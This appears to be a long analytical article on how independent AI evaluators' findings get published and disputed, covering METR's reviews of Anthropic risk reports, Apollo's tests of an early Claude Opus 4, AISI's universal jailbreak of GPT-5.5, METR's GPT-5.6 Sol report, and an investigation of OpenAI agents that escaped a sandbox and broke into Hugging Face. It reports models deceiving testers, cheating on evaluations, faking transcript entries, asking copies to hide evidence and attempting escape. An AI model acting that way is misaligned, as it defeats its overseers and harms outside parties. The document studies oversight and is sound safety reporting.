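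Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, which the company used as an early warning for other fields because it was the field it understood best. By then most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work alone were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR had criticised in March.

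METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) breaks this argument into five claims and rates each one on "analytical rigour" (whether the reasoning supports the claim), "adequacy of information" (whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly), and "agreement" (whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from any source).

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
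|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to doing so | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issue(s) | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
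| The same would hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

Below the table, METR listed the passages it disagreed with and graded each issue minor, significant or critical, using the same scale as in 2025. A claim with only minor issues is still rated "sufficient" in the table, but a single significant issue is enough to change the rating. Only the list shows how many issues there are and what they are.

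METR again published two versions of its review together. The "original" covers the public report as it stood on 27 April. The "updated" version takes into account the corrections METR expected, and contains four significant and three minor issues. Its appendix reprints the one significant and one minor issue that METR had removed, and explains why it removed each. The March appendix had listed the removed issues without explanations.

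### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In the table, METR agrees that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk was very low, but it is uncertain whether the model's inability to automate research is enough to establish low risk. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but still agreed with the conclusion because it had tested the model itself and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

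Both the agreement and the criticism need to be on the record. If METR had published only its agreement, Anthropic's directors could reasonably have thought that the report had passed review, and the company's staff could have used the same survey for the next model. That model would not have months of uneventful public use behind it when Anthropic was deciding whether to release it. METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

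If METR had published only its criticism, readers might have concluded that it considered Opus 4.6 dangerous. Companies criticized in this way might also become less willing to show reviewers their evidence.

The severity grades are harder to interpret for the same reason. METR found no critical issues, but it explained that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. The grade "significant" therefore depends partly on the date of the review. The survey was no stronger in May than in February, but by May METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion. To interpret the grades, later readers need to know what other evidence METR had when it assigned them.

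### The employee who never answered the question

Two findings about the survey show why METR could drop one issue and had to keep another.

Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

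Anthropic then direct-messaged those five employees to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

While METR was reviewing the report, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic considered the omission harmless because this person "was clearly answering something different". METR disagreed with how Anthropic had counted the reply and proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

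METR graded this a significant issue with the information in the report. The difference was only between 15 and 16, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and the company had presented a missing answer as a "no". METR made a related mistake in its own March reviews, where it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. It corrected this account only after Anthropic gave it more detail about the survey, and the March reviews still contain the older version.

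Anthropic could correct this problem by changing a sentence. METR expected it to do so and removed the issue from the updated review, noting this assumption in a footnote. METR did the same with a minor issue, the report's omission of the word "modest" from its description of the survey question.

Strictly speaking, neither issue was closed on 8 May, because METR had not yet seen a corrected public report. Someone who read only the updated review would see the information rated "sufficient" and might think the error had been corrected. The original review and the appendix make this misreading less likely.

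A related finding stayed open as a minor issue. Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so an employee who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer would not have received a message. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

### The answer "below 50%"

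The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw no chance and one who saw a 45% chance would both have ticked it.

If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic could have reported accurately that nobody thought the model likely to reach the threshold. A 40% chance would still be far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR pointed out that, from the answers to this question alone, the true figure could lie anywhere between zero and 50%.

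Anthropic could not fix this by rewording the risk report, because it had never collected more precise answers. It would have had to ask employees again, find other evidence or weaken its claim. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting employees write in any percentage. METR kept the finding as a significant issue in its updated review.

METR also questioned whether employees could judge such things accurately, a significant problem that better answer options would not have solved. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%. METR was especially sceptical that employees could predict the upper limit of a model's capabilities when they had not used it for long.

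The survey's presentation may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and its most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR graded both this framing and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

The other two significant issues would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic assumed that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally supported by comparisons between fields. METR also objected that research could become dangerous without being fully automated. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, AI progress could still accelerate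 greatly. Proof that Opus 4.6 could not completely replace Anthropic's researchers would therefore not rule out this danger.

### Timetable and publication terms

The May review took nine weeks. It officially began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It sent both versions of the finished review on 27 April and published them on 8 May.

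Anthropic had therefore received METR's list a month before METR finalized the text of the original review, but the public report still contained the miscount. METR's account of the process mentions no deadline for correcting the miscount. By comparison, a certification body can withhold a certificate until the client has dealt with a major failure.

METR was bound by a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic read all the reviews before publication. In 2025 Anthropic changed nothing, and METR described an informal understanding that the company was reading to catch confidential information. In March 2026 METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. In May nobody removed or reworded anything for confidentiality.

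Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It could have blocked a review because it disliked the findings, without claiming that any sentence was confidential. Anthropic did not use the veto, even on a review that called its evidence inadequate. An unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes, though nothing in the published reviews shows that this one did.

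Two other terms offered some protection. METR could tell readers if Anthropic had redacted anything from its reviews, and it could say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, outsiders would at least have known to ask why. METR wanted future agreements to allow Anthropic only to redact reviews, which would bring them closer to the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

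### Anthropic's internal reviews

Anthropic also had its own employees review the risk reports. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, did the first internal review. Anthropic published this team's review of the 2025 pilot report together with METR's. Both groups endorsed the report's conclusion but criticised some of its arguments and evidence, according to *Sabotage Risk Report*, a summary on an unofficial website about the company.

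As with the pilot report, METR saw Anthropic's internal reviews during its work in 2026. It received a draft from the same team for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and an internal review in the non-public supplement for the February Risk Report.

Employees can raise problems that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. By reading a draft of their internal review, METR could learn which parts of the argument had already worried people inside the company. This also makes the two reviews less independent. If both reviews contain the same objection, METR may have found it separately or read it in the draft. METR said it tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, but a reader can't always tell whether the internal review was the source.

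Anthropic could also have used an internal review as its formal answer to METR, but it does not seem to have done so. The internal teams examined Anthropic's report at roughly the same time as METR, so their drafts were not replies to METR's findings.

### What happened to the open findings

METR's May review quotes several explanations that Anthropic gave in correspondence, but it contains no management response. The finding was open on 8 May, and the review does not record whether Anthropic agreed with the criticism of the "below 50%" option, disputed it, accepted the risk or planned to run a better survey. It also names no Anthropic employee accountable for the decision.

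Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the May review or announced the corrections that METR expected. Its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists three new versions of the policy that spring, but no revision of the February report in the entries up to 26 May. The log mainly covers the policy, so Anthropic may have corrected the report without mentioning it there. It is also unclear whether Anthropic published the update to the sabotage report. In mid-July, METR's web page still said that METR expected a public update, but METR may simply not have edited the page.

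METR's promise of a further review did not cover the possibility that Anthropic would leave its published reports unchanged. In that case, METR's updated reviews would describe corrections that Anthropic never published, and only METR's original reviews would match the published reports.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The post describes the rating as unchanged, although the February summary had put the risk at "very low". Anthropic had relied on the staff survey because its tests were saturated, so METR's objections to that survey had become more relevant.

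By then Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included rules on external review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), said in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thought it should next time. METR does not appear to have published a review of how the August report handles METR's May findings, so the public status of those findings is still "open".

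The question of training pressure, which METR had raised in 2025, also came back when Anthropic disclosed that chain-of-thought text had accidentally entered the reward calculation in an estimated 2.7% of training episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic considered this figure a lower bound and planned new controls to bring it below 0.1%. Anthropic had found a similar problem in 2025, after METR questioned its first answer. METR's reviews give findings no permanent numbers, so a reader has to know the 2025 review well to connect the two events.

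## Disputed findings in system cards and evaluators' own reports

METR published its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own website, where it could explain each objection at length. Other evaluators rely on the developer's system card to publish their findings. Anthropic published Apollo Research's findings this way in 2025, and OpenAI published the UK AI Security Institute's in 2026. METR also wrote two reports of its own in 2026, under different terms from its reviews of Anthropic.

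### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) quotes Apollo's summary in eight points.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model it had studied. The model sometimes kept up its deception when testers asked follow-up questions. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading software, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo also found that the snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems, and that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm while scheming. But because it schemed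 so often when deception served its goal, Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic replied directly below the quotation that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed most, but not all, of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet corrected when Apollo ran the tests. The snapshot followed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, far too readily.

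Anthropic accepted Apollo's observations but partly disputed their severity. It also questioned how much the tests showed about absolute levels of risk, because most of Apollo's system prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and none asked for an ordinary helpful and harmless assistant. Some details were plainly artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co."

### What Anthropic did not retest

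Anthropic disclosed that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so the fix is unverified on the public record. Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models in such situations, based partly on similar scenarios run with its own automated audit tool.

Anthropic had some grounds for releasing the model anyway. Apollo did not expect the snapshot to cause a catastrophe, and few customers would write prompts as extreme as Apollo's. But Anthropic's testers also found that once the model believed it had begun to escape from the company's servers, it would generally continue trying. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the final model. The company did not consider it an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and had found that its models generally avoided starting such attempts.

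A retest could also have found problems that the first test missed. If a model schemes whenever a prompt invites it to, testers keep seeing the same obvious fault and may learn little about how the model would behave without it.

Anthropic replied to Apollo in the company's name. Elsewhere in the card, it said that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, had decided which level of safeguards the model needed. They considered third-party assessments among other evidence, but Anthropic did not say whether either of them had read Apollo's advice. In its reply, Anthropic also did not address the advice against using the snapshot internally, so the exchange doesn't show whether its staff did so.

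Apollo Research has treated the quoted summary as its own. In a June 2025 post, it repeated one of the findings, introducing it with "In the Claude-4 system card, we state". Apollo's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, also gives the date of the Claude entry, the scope of the tests and the finding on strategic deception. Readers can therefore confirm on Apollo's own website that it tested only an early snapshot.

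Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice on 24 May, within days of the card's publication, and cited the card as its source. The article also noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing cards for new models. If an evaluator's objection is recorded only in the developer's card, the public has no record of it until the developer publishes the card.

### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-5.5

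OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much better at hacking than its earlier models. OpenAI released it to the public in April 2026. The company relied on safeguards, including trained refusals, automated monitoring and action against suspicious accounts, to block dangerous requests. Vetted security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before the release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model carried out longer tasks in several steps. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the jailbreak.

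OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because of what OpenAI called "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI wrote that it remained committed to working with AISI on safeguards, but it did not describe the updates in that passage, give a date for another test, or say who would arrange one.

AISI published its own account on 30 April, a week after the card, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog that day. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI also wrote that a configuration issue had prevented it from verifying the final version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave the same sequence of events. OpenAI and AISI therefore agreed about the weakness and the missing check, but left open whether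 the repair worked.

Immediately after the passage on AISI, the card describes separate tests by other outside experts. OpenAI reported that its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns", but it did not state that AISI's jailbreak was among them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) omitted the limit to "these campaigns" when it summarised OpenAI's claim, which made the result sound broader than it was.

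Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, still concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He also objected that developers are not obliged to listen to their evaluators. He accepted that the updated safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning accounts that raised too many warnings.

OpenAI recorded a different gap more fully in the same card. SecureBio had tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the deployed model. The card says SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. The entry gives no deadline, but later readers know what follow-up to look for. The entry on AISI contains no such plan.

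Most sentences in the SecureBio passage attribute the conclusions to SecureBio, but one begins "Overall, we found" and describes how the models steered risky questions towards safer answers. "We" could mean OpenAI, which wrote the card, or the sentence could come from SecureBio's own report. Anthropic avoided this ambiguity by setting Apollo's summary apart as a quotation.

### Different scores for the same model

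OpenAI's card and AISI's account also differ on how well GPT-5.5 performed. According to the card, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder, citing AISI, reported two of ten. The card lists a single-attempt success rate of 66.7% on AISI's expert tasks, while The Decoder reported an average of 71.4%. The two percentages appear to be the same measure, because GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both accounts.

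Neither the card nor The Decoder's article explains the difference. AISI may have run more attempts or tested a later version after it sent OpenAI its first results. The change is small compared with the margin of error, but it moved GPT-5.5 from second place on the expert tasks in the card to first in The Decoder's article, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A reader with only the card would not know that AISI later published higher scores.

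### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. In an opening note on its independence, METR said that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

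| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In its own report, it could print all three and explain the problem. A developer with room for only one figure in a system card might have printed 11.3 hours and given readers a false impression of precision.

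METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and that the model fell short of the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Its summary doesn't include those scores, so readers can't reproduce that part of the reasoning from it.

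OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed these incidents. It warned that a future model that misbehaved less often in tests might just be better at avoiding detection, and that ordinary testing before release could not rule this out.

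### The right to block a conclusion

In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR wrote that the review did not change the post's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also defended the arrangement as a step forward, and thought it reasonable for developers to check for accidental disclosure of their secrets.

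This right matters most when the private evidence is more alarming than the public evidence. Suppose the public test results had looked ordinary, but METR had concluded from OpenAI's private incident records that the model was dangerous. OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion and allowed METR to publish the test results. Readers would have seen a short, unremarkable report with no sign that the two organisations disagreed.

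OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. One excerpt requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and it treats as confidential the output of any model, including individual versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released to the public. An evaluator that tested an early snapshot of an OpenAI model, as Apollo did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, could therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish its findings even after the finished model was on sale. Under another excerpt, confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

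### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had stronger rights over its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, which studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly resistant to the company's efforts to stop it.

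METR first prepared a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could keep some of the evidence for a criticism out of the public report, but they could not veto the criticism because they had no right to approve that report.

The companies commented on METR's draft, but the executive summary doesn't list their comments or describe any remaining disagreement. It therefore doesn't show whether the companies accepted every finding or METR settled some objections in the private reports.

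METR summarised the redactions in one sentence, stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions. If a company had done so, METR would have had to give a "qualified" statement, much like a financial auditor's qualified opinion, warning readers that it had relied on evidence they could not see. The companies could also anonymise their information, and METR objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious.

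METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it makes some findings hard to attribute to a particular company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, says that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but were "of variable quality". It does not say which company had the weakest system, so no company has a public criticism that it clearly needs to answer.

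METR gave more detail about Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent several weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that the software would have caught these attempts almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This qualification helps readers better judge the weakness, and a developer might have wanted to add it in its reply.

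### Comparing the two kinds of record

Unlike an evaluator's own report, a system card that includes the evaluator's warning confirms that the developer received it. Apollo's list of assessments shows what Apollo concluded, but Anthropic's card also proves that the company knew of the advice when it released the model.

The card also brings the finding to people deciding whether to use the model, many of whom would never visit an evaluator's website. But the developer decides how much of the finding to print and what to put next to it. This control doesn't always produce a flattering account, since Anthropic printed advice that embarrassed it. Still, readers usually can't check how complete an account is unless the evaluator publishes its own.

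An evaluator's report preserves doubts about the evidence better than a system card does, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show, but it may include less of the company's side of a dispute. METR's executive summary contains no replies from the four companies, while Anthropic's card gives both Apollo's advice and the company's reasons for discounting part of it.

Readers learn the most when they have both documents, as they do for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card names the company that had to fix the safeguards. AISI's account confirms that the institute had not verified the fix and adds the difference in scores.

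OpenAI has also reported using a fuller format, for its gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Outside experts had recommended changes to its methods for estimating the worst harm the models could do. OpenAI wrote that it recorded in its research paper and system card which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is close to the management response that auditors in other fields expect. A similar entry for AISI in the GPT-5.5 card could have described the updates and given OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model before AISI had verified them.

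### Tracing later edits

Anthropic put a dated changelog at the front of its Claude 4 system card. In July 2025 it added a footnote and corrected minor formatting errors. In September it corrected test scores, four weeks after publishing the right ones in a separate document about Claude Opus 4.1. The changelog lists no change to Apollo's advice or to Anthropic's reply. Readers can check this against the first version of the card, which is at a separate web address.

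OpenAI's note on the GPT-5.5 card is less precise. OpenAI wrote that it had updated the card on 24 April, one day after publication, to add information about safeguards for customers who connect their own software to the model, but it did not identify the new passages. The AISI entry also concerns safeguards, so a reader would need a copy from 23 April to be sure that OpenAI had not changed it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its August changes in a separate document that refers to the original card, which makes the sequence easier to follow.

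The paired versions of METR's May review of Anthropic are easier still to compare. METR did not publish paired versions showing the changes made to its other two reports before publication, so readers must rely on METR's statements that OpenAI's review left the conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged and that its edits to the Frontier Risk Report were minor.

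## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on its own models, AI agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and made it public the next day.

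OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, and announced this on 29 July in an update to its first post about the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Two METR employees did the work with Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

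### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, had contributed to the behaviour.

METR had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. The study period ended on 13 July, although agents kept compromising more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

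These limits determined in advance what the two organisations could disagree about. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had looked into an alert on 27 June, linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. An auditor might have called that a serious mistake or a reasonable decision at the time, but METR could not make either judgement.

### From two days to six

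METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It started with about 80 transcripts of the agents' work and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 others and a full copy of the main message board the agents had improvised, but the copy arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, on 1 August, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it was unsure how complete the data were.

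OpenAI commented the next day and invited the investigators back. On 3 August METR described the broader data it would need, but offered to continue with what it had if the report stated the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need much more time to assemble the complete data.

On its second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR tested how much it was missing. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. METR found three, and OpenAI found six after a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

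METR published both counts and explained both methods, so readers can follow this small difference. It was easy to settle because both sides could run the same test on the same data. OpenAI's check confirmed that METR's transcripts were far from complete, and the company invited METR back for 15 and 16 August to examine a much larger set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agents behind another six.

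The new transcripts changed METR's findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. If METR had published after the second visit, its report would have missed an important form of concealment, and its warning about incomplete data would have been the only clue that something was missing.

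### Redactions and edits

METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of its work in general language. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which included nearly all of METR's evidence. This redaction right was narrower, at least as written, than the right of approval OpenAI had held over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR stated, as it had in its Frontier Risk Report, that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. It marked many of the removals where they occurred. Its private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the agent had meant. The brackets let readers distinguish an agent's words from METR's interpretation of them, which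 is important when a finding concerns motives.

Some redactions still prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing from the transcripts because their virtual computers had reset. It thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment. The figure matters little here because the test with 100 messages gave a similar result. Such a redaction would do more harm if the finding were disputed and had no other evidence to support it.

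OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions. In response, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. An appendix dates the drafts and rounds of comments, but METR did not publish the drafts or list OpenAI's comments. Without paired versions like those of the Anthropic reviews, readers can't tell which passages became milder, sharper or more accurate.

Changes in emphasis are especially hard to judge without the drafts. If an investigator moves a finding from the first page to an appendix, it is still in the report, but fewer people will read it.

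### How future access affected the wording

METR disclosed in a footnote that two other concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. It nevertheless stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

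Unlike METR's similar admission about its Frontier Risk Report, its admission about this investigation does not make clear whether METR dropped any claims or only softened some sentences. OpenAI would not have had to ask for such changes, because an investigator who hopes to be invited back can tone down a criticism before the company sees the first draft.

In the same report, METR thanked OpenAI and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also raised METR's limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small units of text) a minute. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to those models for its analysis.

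However, METR had less access than it thinks such investigations need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

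METR's wish for future access could have led it to inflate its praise as well as soften its criticism. Readers can check the praise against dates and quantities, but they can't check for criticism that METR may have left out in the same way. METR did publish findings that reflected badly on OpenAI's models, including that about 700 agents joined the attack and that it found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. The footnote is therefore a better reason to be careful about what the report may omit than to doubt the findings it includes.

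### The two reports compared

OpenAI wrote that the work of METR and Redwood had informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside METR's scope. OpenAI had received a nearly final version of METR's report on 21 August, so only OpenAI could compare the two accounts and comment on any differences before publication.

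| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Role of impossible tasks | They drove agents to look for ways to cheat | They were a significant factor; 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved |
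| Main reason for attacking Hugging Face | To learn how the automatic scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Tampering with records | At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Attempts to deceive people | Rare and weak | Little evidence |
| Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July | Two | 14 |

Neither organisation stated in its report that it disagreed with the other on any of these subjects, so readers can find the differences only by reading both reports.

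The most important difference concerns the agents' motive. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this appeared to be the primary motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

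OpenAI could reasonably have questioned those percentages. METR had not had time to inspect the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. METR had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

OpenAI raised none of these objections in its technical report, where it wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post OpenAI published the same day, again called the search for solutions a primary driver. But it added that most agents already had the correct answer, and that many continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. On this point the post is closer to METR's report than to the technical report.

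METR and Redwood were blunter with the press. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their statement that the agents attacked mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". She also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. But METR did summarise the instructions, in which the researchers told the agents to use only one specified method and warned that they would fail if they used another.

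The agents' motive affects which remedy makes sense. Hiding the answers better can help if agents are only trying to get the answers, but it will not stop agents that are trying to deceive whatever checks their work. OpenAI's plans include training models not to exploit weaknesses in graders and oversight, which addresses deception, even though the company stressed the search for answers in its technical report.

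The statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. METR found faked entries in about 7% of its transcripts, although all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI may have meant that no agent had erased earlier entries, and METR saw no erasures either. Or OpenAI may keep separate logs for its graders and monitors, though METR guessed that a scoring model would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. OpenAI could have resolved the question by stating which logs it meant.

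The two reports also give different numbers of credentials, but this matters much less. Both place the discovery at about 9:40 on 10 July, and METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical details. It is still surprising that the difference remained after several rounds of comments.

### Evidence and fixes

METR and Redwood Research both host the investigation report, so it does not depend on a single website. Most of the evidence is less secure, because METR examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Several footnotes identify details that METR could not confirm after leaving, and it no longer remembered some of the searches it had run on the first visit. METR would therefore probably need OpenAI's help to defend a finding that the company later disputed.

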